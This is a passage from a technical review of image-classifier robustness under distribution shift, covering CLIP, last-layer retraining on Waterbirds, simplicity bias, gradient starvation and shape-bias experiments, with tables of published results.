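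The line also depends on how the models differ. If they all gave the background a weight of 0.5 and differed only in how much noise they added to the two cues, accuracy before and after the shift would rise together under all three shifts, though reversing the background would still greatly lower every model's accuracy. Similar networks can thus fall close to a line even when all of them rely on a spurious feature.

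*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates the reversed case, with colour as the spurious feature. Colour matches the label with probability p in training and 1 − p in the test. As p rises to 0.98, a classifier trained in the ordinary way relies increasingly on colour. Its training accuracy approaches 99%, while its accuracy under the shift falls to about 14%. A classifier that uses only shape stays near 85% on both.

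### Shifts that break the line

One of the exceptions Miller and colleagues found was Camelyon17, a set of breast tissue images from several hospitals. Among models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. The hospitals differed mainly in how they stained and photographed the tissue. Strong data augmentation reduced the variation in accuracy but did not remove it.

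Gaussian noise was another exception, with an R² of only 0.44 on noisy CIFAR-10 images. The theory predicts a line if noise affects each direction in proportion to how much the images vary in it. Miller and colleagues therefore generated noise with the same covariance as CIFAR-10, which gives it roughly the same balance of coarse and fine patterns as the images, and R² rose to 0.93. This fits the frequency experiments. White noise obscures fine detail first, so networks that are equally accurate on clean images probably differ in accuracy on noisy ones if they rely on fine detail to different degrees.

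In *Models Out Of Line*, Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022) found that training can restore the linear relationship between accuracy before and after a shift. They compared CIFAR-10 networks with different numbers of weights removed. When the networks trained without augmentation, the line relating accuracy on clean images to accuracy on images with Gaussian noise sloped downwards and had an R² of 0.23, averaged over three architectures. When they trained on images with Gaussian noise, the line sloped upwards with an R² of 0.94. Noise is not much of a shift for networks trained on it, so one would expect their accuracy on clean and noisy images to rise together.

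In real data, too, accuracy under shift sometimes falls as in-distribution accuracy rises. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) found this pattern in several datasets and concluded that high accuracy under shift sometimes requires giving up in-distribution accuracy. Researchers commonly use in-distribution accuracy to choose which version of a model to test. When the pattern holds, this discards the most robust versions before anyone tests them under shift, so researchers who select models this way can't discover the trade-off.

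### Benchmarks that leave spurious features intact

Methods for removing spurious features have a poor record. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared methods for generalising to new kinds of images on seven datasets. Ordinary training did as well as the best of them when carefully implemented. This could mean that spurious features do little harm in practice.

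*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that the benchmarks are flawed because most of them don't change the relation between spurious features and labels enough to hurt a model that relies on it. They therefore can't measure the benefit of removing those features. The paper derives conditions under which a shift would be a valid test, and shows that accuracy before and after such a shift should not have a strong positive correlation, although it does on most of the popular benchmarks.

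I think this is right about what the benchmarks can measure, but it doesn't show how often spurious features do harm. If almost every cow photograph a system will receive shows the cow on grass, a benchmark with cows on grass is realistic. A test with cows on beaches is better for finding out what a network relies on, but worse for estimating its average accuracy in use.

Averages can also hide groups of images on which better models do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to find them:

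1. Train hundreds or thousands of models on the same data, and record which shifted test images each one classifies correctly.
2. Choose the size of the subset to look for.
3. Search for the subset of that size on which accuracy has the most negative correlation with in-distribution accuracy.
4. Check the correlation on models that the search didn't use.

The search gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent, because there are far too many subsets to try them all. The table shows the largest subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower:

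| Shifted test set | Images | Largest subset | Models trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) | 1,800 |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) | 944 |
| Objects from a different photo collection | 2,656 | 800 (30%) | 4,200 |
| Wildlife at a new camera site | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) | 2,980 |
| Sketches, after training on photos, paintings and cartoons | 3,929 | 250 (6%) | 2,804 |

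For the X-rays, the correlation between accuracy before and after the shift was 0.86 on the full test set and −0.60 on the subset of 55,000 images. The other 23% of the images must therefore account for the positive correlation. The subset contained more patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs, so a hospital that chose the model with the highest average accuracy could have made diagnosis worse for these patients.

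A search for negative correlations will tend to find some, so the controls are important. The correlation stayed strongly positive on random subsets and was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong. The negative correlation persisted, though more weakly, when the search used some architecture families and the check used others.

These subsets are also evidence against the model that gives each classifier a single skill and each image a single difficulty. In that model, a more skilled classifier is more likely to be right about every image, so a large subset could reverse the trend only by chance. Better classifiers must therefore differ from worse ones in more than one respect.

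Spurious features may not always be the cause. Wrong labels could have the same effect, because a better model would give the true answer more often and be marked wrong for it. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that their method doesn't merely pick out mislabelled images, since the most frequently misclassified images showed almost no correlation. But that control uses images that most models get wrong, so it could miss wrong labels on borderline X-rays, which might affect the scores of only some models. For the photo datasets, their attempts to describe the subsets automatically gave inconsistent results.

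### What sets robust models apart

Some networks rise above the line, and the best known are versions of CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP learned to match images with captions, using 400 million pairs from the web. It can classify ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet, by comparing each photograph with written descriptions of the classes. Researchers call this zero-shot classification.

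Part of the advantage may come from not training on the benchmark. Miller and colleagues took ImageNet networks with no CIFAR-10 training and tested them on CIFAR-10 and its replication, CIFAR-10.2. These networks lost less accuracy between the two test sets than networks trained on CIFAR-10 did. So some of the usual loss probably comes from features that are more predictive in CIFAR-10 than in CIFAR-10.2. The rest seems to come from harder images in CIFAR-10.2, because the ImageNet networks lost some accuracy too.

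Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet (training it further on that dataset) similarly raises its ImageNet accuracy but erodes its effective robustness, according to earlier work that Fridovich-Keil and colleagues describe. Averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned networks can keep much of both.

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues used 33 such averages to look for a property that predicts robustness. Each wave in an image's Fourier transform has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position), and the phases carry most of the information about edges and layout. The team gradually replaced either the amplitudes or the low-frequency phases of one photograph with those of another, in 100 steps, and measured how erratically a network's predictions changed along the way.

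The next table compares how well ImageNet accuracy and this sensitivity to phase predict the accuracy of the 33 CLIP networks under shift, as R²:

| Test set | ImageNet accuracy | Sensitivity to phase |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-v2 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.31 | 0.93 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| ObjectNet | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.42 | 0.97 |

Networks with steadier predictions were more accurate on all five test sets. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues suggest that CLIP is more robust because it is less sensitive to changes that don't alter what an image means to people.

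The evidence for this is weaker than the high R² values suggest. The 33 networks are mixtures of only three pairs, and mixing changes robustness and ImageNet accuracy in different ways, so ImageNet accuracy was bound to be a poor predictor. Among 33 networks unrelated to CLIP, the relation was reversed, and networks with more erratic predictions did better on ObjectNet. The R² was 0.48, compared with 0.97 for ImageNet accuracy. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues stress that their results are correlational and that no single measurement was best for every shift.

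The evidence about CLIP's training data is stronger, because Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) varied the possible causes of CLIP's robustness separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*. They considered the number of training images, the diversity of those images, the training objective, and the use of text in training and at test time. Diversity was the main cause, and the others contributed little or nothing. To test the effect of language, they recovered the original Flickr text for part of ImageNet and trained networks on the images with that text. Learning from captions did not make the networks robust when the training images still came from ImageNet.

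This fits the finding that networks trained on a random subset of ImageNet fall on the same line as networks trained on all of it. Varied images can break the link between an object and its usual background or style, which makes spurious features less useful in training. They can also include the kinds of images that are meant to be new in a test. ImageNet-R, for example, contains drawings and toys, which are common on the web, so it may be a much smaller shift for CLIP, which was trained on web images, than for a network trained on ImageNet.

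In *Interpreting CLIP* (2024), Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues compared the internals of 16 zero-shot CLIP networks with those of less robust networks of the same architectures. Only the robust networks had "outlier features", a few internal directions with much stronger activations than the rest. The CLIP networks also encoded more distinct concepts, but this did not reliably indicate robustness and may instead come from learning with language. Neither result shows which image properties, such as outlines or textures, make CLIP more accurate under shift.

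### Web-trained models and the older corruption tests

Blur and compression damage are common in web images, so a high score on ImageNet-C may mean that a model has learned features that survive damage, or that it has seen similar damage in training. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) made this argument in *LAION-C* and concluded that most ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer out of distribution for models trained on large collections of web images.

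Researchers designed six new distortions that should be rare even on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other images. Many models struggled with them, including general-purpose systems of the time such as GPT-4o and Gemini. But the best models matched or outperformed the best human participants, although people had usually done better than models on earlier tests of this kind. Prior exposure to common corruptions is therefore unlikely to explain all of the robustness of web-trained models.

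The same uncertainty affects effective robustness. For a model trained on the web, ImageNet is not the training distribution, and either test set may contain images the model has already seen. When Salaudeen and colleagues tested zero-shot vision-language models on the subsets chosen by OODSelect, accuracy on those subsets correlated with accuracy on the original test sets at 0.62 or higher. They caution against reading this as robustness to spurious features, because both sets of images could be new to these models, or both could have been in their training data.

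## Robust features that networks learn but do not use, 2020 to 2025

A network that fails under a distribution shift may never have learned a feature that survives the shift, or it may encode such a feature in its hidden layers but give it too little weight in the final one. Comparing accuracy across test sets doesn't distinguish these two problems. The second takes much less computation to fix. The final layer of a typical classifier only takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs (2,048 of them in ResNet-50), so giving that layer new weights would be enough.

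### Decoding features from hidden layers

Hermann and Lampinen tested how well networks represent a feature they could use but don't need. They made images that combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, then trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on sets in which two of these features each predicted the class perfectly. They then froze the networks and trained linear decoders on the hidden layers. When colour and shape both predicted the class, colour was much easier to decode, and when shape and texture did, shape was easier. The neglected feature was sometimes harder to decode than it was from an untrained network.

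The more easily a decoder could read a feature from an untrained network, the more the trained networks preferred it. On these images they favoured shape over texture, unlike networks trained on ImageNet, so the preference depends on how the features appear in the data.

A second experiment used lists of 32 ones and zeros instead of images. A single linear layer could compute the easy feature, while the hard one required combining inputs non-linearly. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, but the network relied more on the easy feature even when it matched only 80% of the time. Decoders could recover the easy feature from the hidden layers even when it did not predict the label. They could reliably recover the hard feature only when the network was using it, so a robust but difficult feature that the network did not use would have been missing from those layers.

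In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) estimated how many neurons in a network encode shape, defined as an object's silhouette, and how many encode texture. They repainted photographs in five textures. For shape, they measured which neurons responded similarly to two versions of the same photograph. For texture, they compared different photographs repainted in the same texture. Of the 2,048 neurons near the end of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs, the method assigned 349 to shape and 692 to texture. After training on stylised images instead, the numbers were 536 and 477.

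The absolute numbers of neurons assigned to shape don't mean much. The method assigned 276 neurons to shape even in a BagNet that sees only 9-pixel patches and so can't detect a whole silhouette.

Islam and colleagues also froze each network and trained a small read-out module of three convolutional layers to mark the pixels that belong to an object. The table gives the overlap between the marked and true regions, where 100 is perfect:

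| ResNet-50 | Silhouette only | Silhouette with correct class |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, frozen | 58.0 | 6.0 |
| Trained on ImageNet, frozen | 79.8 | 61.6 |
| Trained for this task along with the read-out | 82.2 | 68.1 |

The frozen ImageNet network was nearly as good for silhouettes as one trained for the task, although its own training had included no outlines. It had acquired most of this information after 10 of the 90 passes through ImageNet, when its silhouette score was 97% of its final value.

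But a read-out module can find an animal's silhouette from the texture of its fur. On repainted photographs, the scores for the ImageNet network were only 45.7 and 8.5, compared with 60.3 and 26.4 for the network trained on stylised images. Much of the shape information in the ImageNet network therefore seems to depend on texture, and might be lost under a shift that changes texture.

### Retraining the last layer on Waterbirds

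In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested more directly whether networks have robust features that they don't use. They kept a network's features, replaced only its final layer, and measured how much its robustness improved.

Their main example was Waterbirds, the set of composite images in which the background usually matches the bird. As *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes, the images show birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto oceans and lakes, or onto bamboo and broadleaf forests. Bird and background define four groups, with these sizes according to *Mind the GAP* (2024):

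| Group | Training images | Validation images |
|---|---|---|
| Land bird on land | 3,498 | 467 |
| Land bird on water | 184 | 466 |
| Water bird on land | 56 | 133 |
| Water bird on water | 1,057 | 133 |

A classifier that used only the background would get 95% of the training images right but every image in the two small groups wrong. Land backgrounds also predict the type of bird more reliably than water backgrounds do. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) calculates that 98.4% of land backgrounds in the training set have a land bird, while 85.2% of water backgrounds have a water bird. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

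Kirichenko and colleagues call their method deep feature reweighting. It works as follows:

1. Take a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and train it further on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, without using the group labels.
2. Discard the final layer and freeze the rest of the network.
3. Collect a balanced set of images that the network didn't train on. Keep all the validation images in the smallest group and randomly choose equally many from each of the others, which gives 4 × 133 = 532 images.
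4. Train a new final layer on the frozen features of these images, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.
5. Repeat the last two steps ten times with different random choices, and average the weights.

In the balanced set, the background does not help predict the bird, so using it does not make the new layer more accurate. The table compares the result with Group DRO, which trains the whole network with more weight on the groups where it does worst and needs a group label for every training image. The average weights each group by its share of the training set.

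| | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 98.1% |
| Ordinary training, new final layer | 92.9% | 94.2% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 93.5% |

The same frozen features thus support two classifiers, one more accurate in distribution and the other more accurate under shift. Average accuracy falls by about four points because the background helps on images like those in the training set. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognise blond hair, and only about 1% of the training images show blond men. A new final layer raised worst-group accuracy on this task from 46.9% to 88.3%.

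*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) repeated the Waterbirds experiment and found a similar improvement in worst-group accuracy, from 72.86% to 92.55%. On photographs of skin lesions, where patches are the spurious feature, worst-group accuracy rose from 64.38% to 85.84%. But accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell significantly, and the paper questions whether retraining stops every unwanted feature from affecting the predictions.

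### Did the network learn the birds from Waterbirds?

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested networks on birds against a plain grey background, without retraining anything. They varied how often the background matched the bird in training:

| Training images | Worst group, normal backgrounds | Worst group, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches half the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
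| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained without mismatched backgrounds could recognise the birds once the background was removed. The last row suggests that spurious correlation isn't the only problem. A network trained on grey backgrounds could not have learned to associate water with water birds, but real backgrounds still lowered its worst-group accuracy by 20 points.

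All these networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so they may have learned good bird features before training on Waterbirds. To rule this out, Kirichenko and colleagues trained smaller networks from scratch on images with two halves. The top half showed the spurious feature, a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half showed the true feature, which was a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck.

When the halves always agreed in training, the networks relied on the top half and got 0% accuracy on the worst group. A new linear classifier trained on the frozen features could identify the digits and clothes in the bottom half with high accuracy, but was much less accurate on the cars and trucks. When the halves disagreed in as few as 1% of the training images, the new classifier could identify all three kinds of object almost as accurately as a network trained on the bottom half alone. A few counterexamples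 can therefore be enough for a network to learn a feature, though not to rely on it.

### The same repair on ImageNet

Last-layer retraining can also show whether an ImageNet network already has the features that stylised images are meant to teach. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a new final layer on stylised photographs, or on stylised and ordinary ones together, and compared it with training the whole network on the same images. The last three columns are accuracies:

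| ResNet-50 | Shape bias | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 21.4% | 76.0% | 23.8% | 39.8% |
| New final layer, stylised | 34.0% | 65.1% | 24.6% | 36.7% |
| Whole network, stylised | 81.4% | 60.3% | 26.9% | 38.1% |
| New final layer, both | 30.6% | 74.5% | 27.2% | 40.7% |
| Whole network, both | 34.7% | 74.6% | 27.6% | 45.7% |

Training only a new final layer on both kinds of image gained 3.4 points on renditions, nearly as much as the 3.8 points from training the whole network. On common corruptions it gained only 0.9 points, compared with 5.9 for the whole network. The ordinary network therefore already contained most of what stylised training adds for drawings and toys, but it lacked most of what that training adds for noise, blur and other damage, or at least a linear layer couldn't extract it from the damaged images.

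Another limit appears in the first two stylised rows, where a new final layer raised shape bias by 13 points, while training the whole network raised it by 60. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested a vision transformer, an attention-based network, that had been trained on the larger ImageNet-21k. A new final layer again improved its shape bias and accuracy on corrupted images, but not its accuracy on renditions.

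### Sufficient features and unknown weights

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, argued more broadly that ordinary training may already learn features good enough for new distributions. They used standard benchmarks in which a network is trained on several kinds of image, such as photographs and clip art, and tested on another. After ordinary training, they froze the features and trained a new linear classifier on images of every kind, including the test kind. They called this "cheating" because the benchmarks forbid training on labelled images from the test distribution, though they never trained on the test images themselves.

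The new classifier beat the best existing methods by about 10 to 15 points. It usually did about as well as a whole network trained with the same forbidden images, though it was about five points worse on a few kinds of image. The ordinary training on the benchmark must have made the features useful, because the same approach didn't work well on a network that had only its initial pretraining. That result also counts against the possibility that the linear classifier did well only because it had enough features to fit almost anything.

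The experiment shows that good weights exist, but not how to find them without labelled images from the new distribution. Rosenfeld and colleagues proposed a method that rescales the features of each training distribution to have the same mean and covariance, then trains one linear classifier on all of them. On Office-Home, a set of everyday objects in four styles, it beat an ordinary linear classifier on the same features by about three points in each style, a far smaller gain than that from knowing the shift. On one part of another benchmark, VLCS, it did 3.6 points worse.

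### Why the easier cue wins

The bias towards easy features can be much stronger than it is on Waterbirds. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as the feature allows. A feature that puts one class on the left and the other on the right needs one piece, while a feature whose values alternate between the classes in five bands needs four.

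Researchers trained networks on data with one simple feature and many complex ones, each of which perfectly predicted the label. To measure how much the networks relied on a feature, they shuffled its values among the test examples, which preserves the range of values but destroys the link with the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex ones had no effect, even when there were 249 of them. Networks trained without the simple feature reached 100% accuracy using the complex ones, so the complex features were not too hard to learn.

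Networks still used only the simple feature when this lowered their accuracy on new examples from the same distribution. When the simple feature allowed at most 95% accuracy and complex ones allowed 100%, the networks got about 95%.

Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in images with a handwritten digit above a car or truck, a design that Kirichenko's team later borrowed. Networks with four modern architectures did not use the vehicles, although a network trained on the vehicles alone was 95.4% accurate. Morwani, Batra and colleagues point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) that evidence for such an extreme bias comes from partly synthetic datasets, where features are easier to define. In real photographs, few features are as easy to learn as a 0 or 1 in a fixed place, and few predict the label perfectly.

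### Gradient starvation

Part of the reason is that networks are trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the loss. Once one feature has made the loss small, further training does little to teach the network another. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) analysed this effect in *Gradient Starvation*, and *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) had already described it.

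Logistic regression with two features is enough to show it. Suppose that each example has a label y of +1 or −1, a strong feature x₁ = 3y and a weak feature x₂ = y. Either identifies the class perfectly. The model gives the right class a probability of

p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)), where m = y(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) = 3w₁ + w₂.

Training minimises the loss −ln p. The gradient makes w₁ grow at a rate of 3(1 − p) and w₂ at a rate of 1 − p. If both weights start at zero, w₁ is always three times w₂, so the strong feature supplies nine tenths of m. As m rises, the growth of w₂ almost stops:

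| m | p | Growth rate of w₂ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.500 | 0 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.269 | 0.10 |
| 2.5 | 92.4% | 0.076 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 0.50 |

Without the strong feature, the same amount of training would bring w₂ to about 2.6 instead of 0.5.

If a shift reverses the strong feature, the total for the right class becomes −4.5 + 0.5 = −4, and the model gets every example wrong. Setting w₁ to zero would make every prediction correct, because w₂ is positive. Last-layer retraining on balanced data makes this kind of correction. In a deep network, however, the hidden layers must first learn to compute the weak feature from pixels, and the shrinking gradient can stop them from doing so. Retraining the last layer then doesn't help, because its inputs don't contain the weak feature.

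Pezeshki and colleagues define one feature as starving another if making the first stronger lowers the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens in a simplified model of very wide networks when two features of unequal strength occur together in the training examples. In the example above, if x₁ were only as strong as x₂, w₂ would be 2.5 when m reached 5, rather than 0.5.

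They also proposed a remedy, spectral decoupling, which penalises large outputs instead of large weights. They tested it on coloured handwritten digits, where the task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9. A quarter of the labels are wrong, so a classifier that reads the digits perfectly scores 75%. Colour matches the label 80% or 90% of the time in training but 10% of the time in the test. Ordinary training gave 91.1% accuracy on the training images and 23.7% on the test images, while spectral decoupling gave 70.0% and 68.4%.

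The second network had still learned to use colour. When Pezeshki and colleagues removed the digits and left only the colour, both networks scored 9.4%. But the second network's predictions from colour were less confident, so the digit could outweigh it. The 68.4% score is an optimistic estimate of performance under an unknown shift, because the team chose the training settings using the test distribution.

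Pezeshki and colleagues suggest that gradient starvation, in which a network ignores weaker features, protects it from overfitting when the dominant features work equally well on the test images. Starvation could therefore improve in-distribution generalisation while reducing robustness to shifts that damage the dominant features.

### Features that a single training run discards

Zhang and Bottou (2022), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, argue that ordinary training leaves out many features that would help later. If a network already has features that predict the training labels, another feature with the same information doesn't reduce the loss further, so training doesn't favor keeping it. Under a new distribution, the two may no longer carry the same information.

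To test this, they trained several copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with identical settings except for the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the images, among other things. They froze the copies, joined their features into one long list and trained a linear classifier on it for a new task. The table compares the result with single networks, including one with four times as many features. iNaturalist is a set of photographs of plants and animals, and CIFAR-100 has small images in 100 classes:

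| Features from | Weights (millions) | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 23.5 | 75.58% | 37.91% | 73.23% |
| One network, four times as wide | 375 | 78.46% | 38.71% | 74.81% |
| Four separate ResNet-50s | 94 | 78.15% | 46.55% | 78.19% |
| Ten separate ResNet-50s | 235 | 78.36% | 49.65% | 79.61% |

The wide network and the ten joined ones are almost equally accurate on ImageNet, but 11 points apart on iNaturalist. This is good evidence that the wide network lacks some useful features, because the final layer was trained on the new task in both cases and could have given more weight to any existing feature.

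Two further experiments suggest that networks find features and then lose them. On tasks with only a few examples per class, Zhang and Bottou joined five snapshots from a single training run and got about the same accuracy as with five separate runs. They also trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with and without weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. Weight decay raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.4% to 94.9%, but it lowered the CIFAR-100 accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the network's features from 49.7% to 29.2%.

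These tests change the task as well as the images, which is a larger change than most distribution shifts. Recognising a new species may require details that no ImageNet class depends on. The test on Camelyon17, a set of lymph node images from breast cancer patients at several hospitals, keeps the task the same. Accuracy at a new hospital averaged 66.6% when training started from a single network and 76.5% when it started from the joined features of 20 networks. The standard deviation between runs fell from 9.8 percentage points to 0.5. However, the final classifiers didn't train on images from the new hospital, so the single networks may have lacked the right features, or had them but weighted them poorly.

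Combining networks helps only if they learn different features. Shah and colleagues found that ensembles, which combine the predictions of several networks, still used none of the complex features in their synthetic data, because each network had learned the same simple one. On Camelyon17, Zhang and Bottou got the best result, 78.2%, from an earlier method that reweights the training data to push networks towards different features.

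Their advice to keep redundant features seems to contradict the proposal by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues to remove redundant information, such as fine detail, from the training data, but a feature in the hidden layers does no harm if the final layer gives it no weight. However, it is hard to choose the weights before the shift happens.

The evidence that networks have unused robust features is strongest when the robust feature is fairly easy to learn and the training data contain at least a few counterexamples, as in Waterbirds. It is weaker for features that are much harder to learn than the spurious one, and for common corruptions, where retraining the whole network helped far more than retraining the last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues report that later work by Izmailov's team found ordinary features highly competitive with those from specialised methods such as Group DRO on several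 problems with spurious correlations. This supports retraining the last layer, but only for shifts where someone has identified the spurious feature and collected images that break the correlation.

Even then, the balanced images may not resemble those the classifier is later used on. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested this by changing the images within the smallest group, for example by altering the mix of bird species in Waterbirds. On coloured digits, the worst-group accuracy of last-layer retraining fell substantially. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy also fell notably for most of the existing methods compared, even though they were designed to handle the correlation between birds and backgrounds.

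## Testing whether shape bias explains robustness, 2021 to 2025

Geirhos and Michaelis's team found that stylised training images raised a network's shape bias and, when mixed with ordinary photographs, improved its accuracy on corrupted ones. They attributed the improvement to the shape bias. *Perceptual Inductive Bias Is What You Need Before Contrastive Learning* (2025) still refers to many studies that link high shape bias to robustness. But stylised images also make the training data far more varied, and the variety alone might explain the improvement.

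### Edges without styles

*Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2021) separated the two explanations using edge maps, which are black-and-white outlines that an edge-detecting network produced from the training photographs. Edge maps remove texture without adding variety of style. The researchers trained 18-layer networks on 20 ImageNet classes, using six kinds of training images. Except for the one trained only on photographs, each network trained for 75 passes on its special images, then 75 on a mixture that included ordinary photographs. All of them reached about 87% accuracy on ordinary test images, so differences in general accuracy can't explain the results.

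The table gives the number of predictions that matched the shape or the texture in 100 conflict images, the shape bias that follows from those numbers, and the average accuracy on 15 common corruptions:

| Special training images | Shape matches | Texture matches | Shape bias | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 0.22 | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 0.94 | 77.6% |
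| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 0.75 | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 0.90 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 0.93 | 71.6% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 0.63 | 79.0% |

Edge maps quadrupled the shape matches but slightly lowered accuracy on corrupted images. The blended images gave the best accuracy with only 22 shape matches.

Mummadi and colleagues ranked the networks by shape matches, which puts the network trained on edge maps ahead of the one trained on stylised photographs. The usual ratio reverses that order because the network trained on stylised photographs matched almost no textures. Their conclusion holds on either measure, since training on edge maps raised the ratio from 0.22 to 0.75 without improving robustness. The pattern also held for three other architectures. With 200 classes, starting from edge maps instead of using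 stylised photographs alone raised shape matches from 273 to 337 out of 880 but lowered accuracy on corrupted images from 52.4% to 47.7%.

They concluded that stylisation works as strong data augmentation and that shape bias is a by-product. Taking the styles from other training photographs worked nearly as well as taking them from paintings.

Training on edge maps could have harmed the network in a way that hid a benefit from shape. The edge-trained network scored higher than the ordinary one on speckle noise (67.8% to 61.3%) but lower on frost (61.0% to 66.6%). The experiment therefore refutes the claim that shape bias is enough to make a network robust, but shape features might still help with particular corruptions.

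In another test, the team took the network trained on ordinary photographs and adjusted only its normalisation layers, which rescale and shift each internal feature. Adjusting them on blurred images raised accuracy on Gaussian blur from 43.0% to 77.3%, and adjusting them on stylised images raised shape matches from 63 to 130 out of 400. Ordinary networks thus seem to learn both shape features and corruption-resistant features but give them little weight. Kirichenko's team gained much less from a new final layer, but they didn't train it on the corruptions, and it couldn't change the earlier layers.

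### The same kind of image with different labels

Another way to separate variety from shape is to keep the stylised images and change their labels. Li, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training*, gave each training photograph the texture of another, such as a chimpanzee with the texture of a lemon. They labelled the results by shape, by texture, or by both. The combined label was

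ỹ = γ·y_s + (1 − γ)·y_t,

where y_s and y_t are the labels for shape and texture. With γ = 0.8, the example counts as 80% chimpanzee and 20% lemon. Gavrikov and Keuper later tested the three resulting ResNet-50s alongside an ordinary one:

| Label on the conflict images | Shape bias | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict images | 0.21 | 76.2% | 41.1% | 36.2% | 24.1% |
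| Texture | 0.20 | 75.3% | 41.8% | 36.8% | 24.3% |
| Shape | 0.28 | 76.2% | 47.6% | 40.6% | 27.9% |
| Both | 0.26 | 76.9% | 48.3% | 40.8% | 28.4% |

Varied images barely improved robustness when the label followed the texture. The augmentation explanation therefore needs qualifying, because variety seems to help when the network has to give the same answer despite it. Shape bias still poorly predicts the size of the benefit. It rose by only 0.07 here, with a gain of 6.5 points on corrupted images, while edge maps had raised it by 0.53 with no gain.

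The combined label gave slightly better results than shape alone on all four tests, but each result comes from a single network. Kalischek, Caye Daudt and colleagues (2022), in *BiasBed*, found that methods for reducing texture bias give very different results from run to run, and even from one pass through the data to the next. They repeated the training and applied significance tests, and the existing methods did not significantly outperform ordinary training on datasets designed to reveal texture bias. However, the significance tests compared ranks across only a few datasets, so they could have missed real differences.

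### Forty-eight versions of ResNet-50

By 2024, researchers had proposed several other biases that might explain robustness. Gavrikov and Keuper tested shape bias and three of these on 48 ResNet-50s, all trained on ImageNet without outside data. Fifteen came from a series of adversarially trained networks, twelve used other data augmentation and ten used newer training recipes. The rest included self-supervised networks and networks trained on stylised images.

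Low-frequency bias is a network's accuracy on low-pass filtered images divided by its accuracy on the originals, averaged over filters that keep the lowest 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of frequencies. High-frequency bias is the same ratio for high-pass filters with those cutoffs.

The critical band is the range of frequencies where added noise stops an observer from recognising objects. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, adapted the test from research on human vision:

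1. Turn photographs grey and reduce their contrast to 20%.
2. Add noise confined to one of seven frequency bands, each an octave wide (the highest frequency is twice the lowest).
3. For each band, find how much noise lowers accuracy to 50%.
4. Fit a bell curve to these thresholds. Its width at half height is the bandwidth, and its peak gives the centre frequency and the greatest sensitivity to noise.

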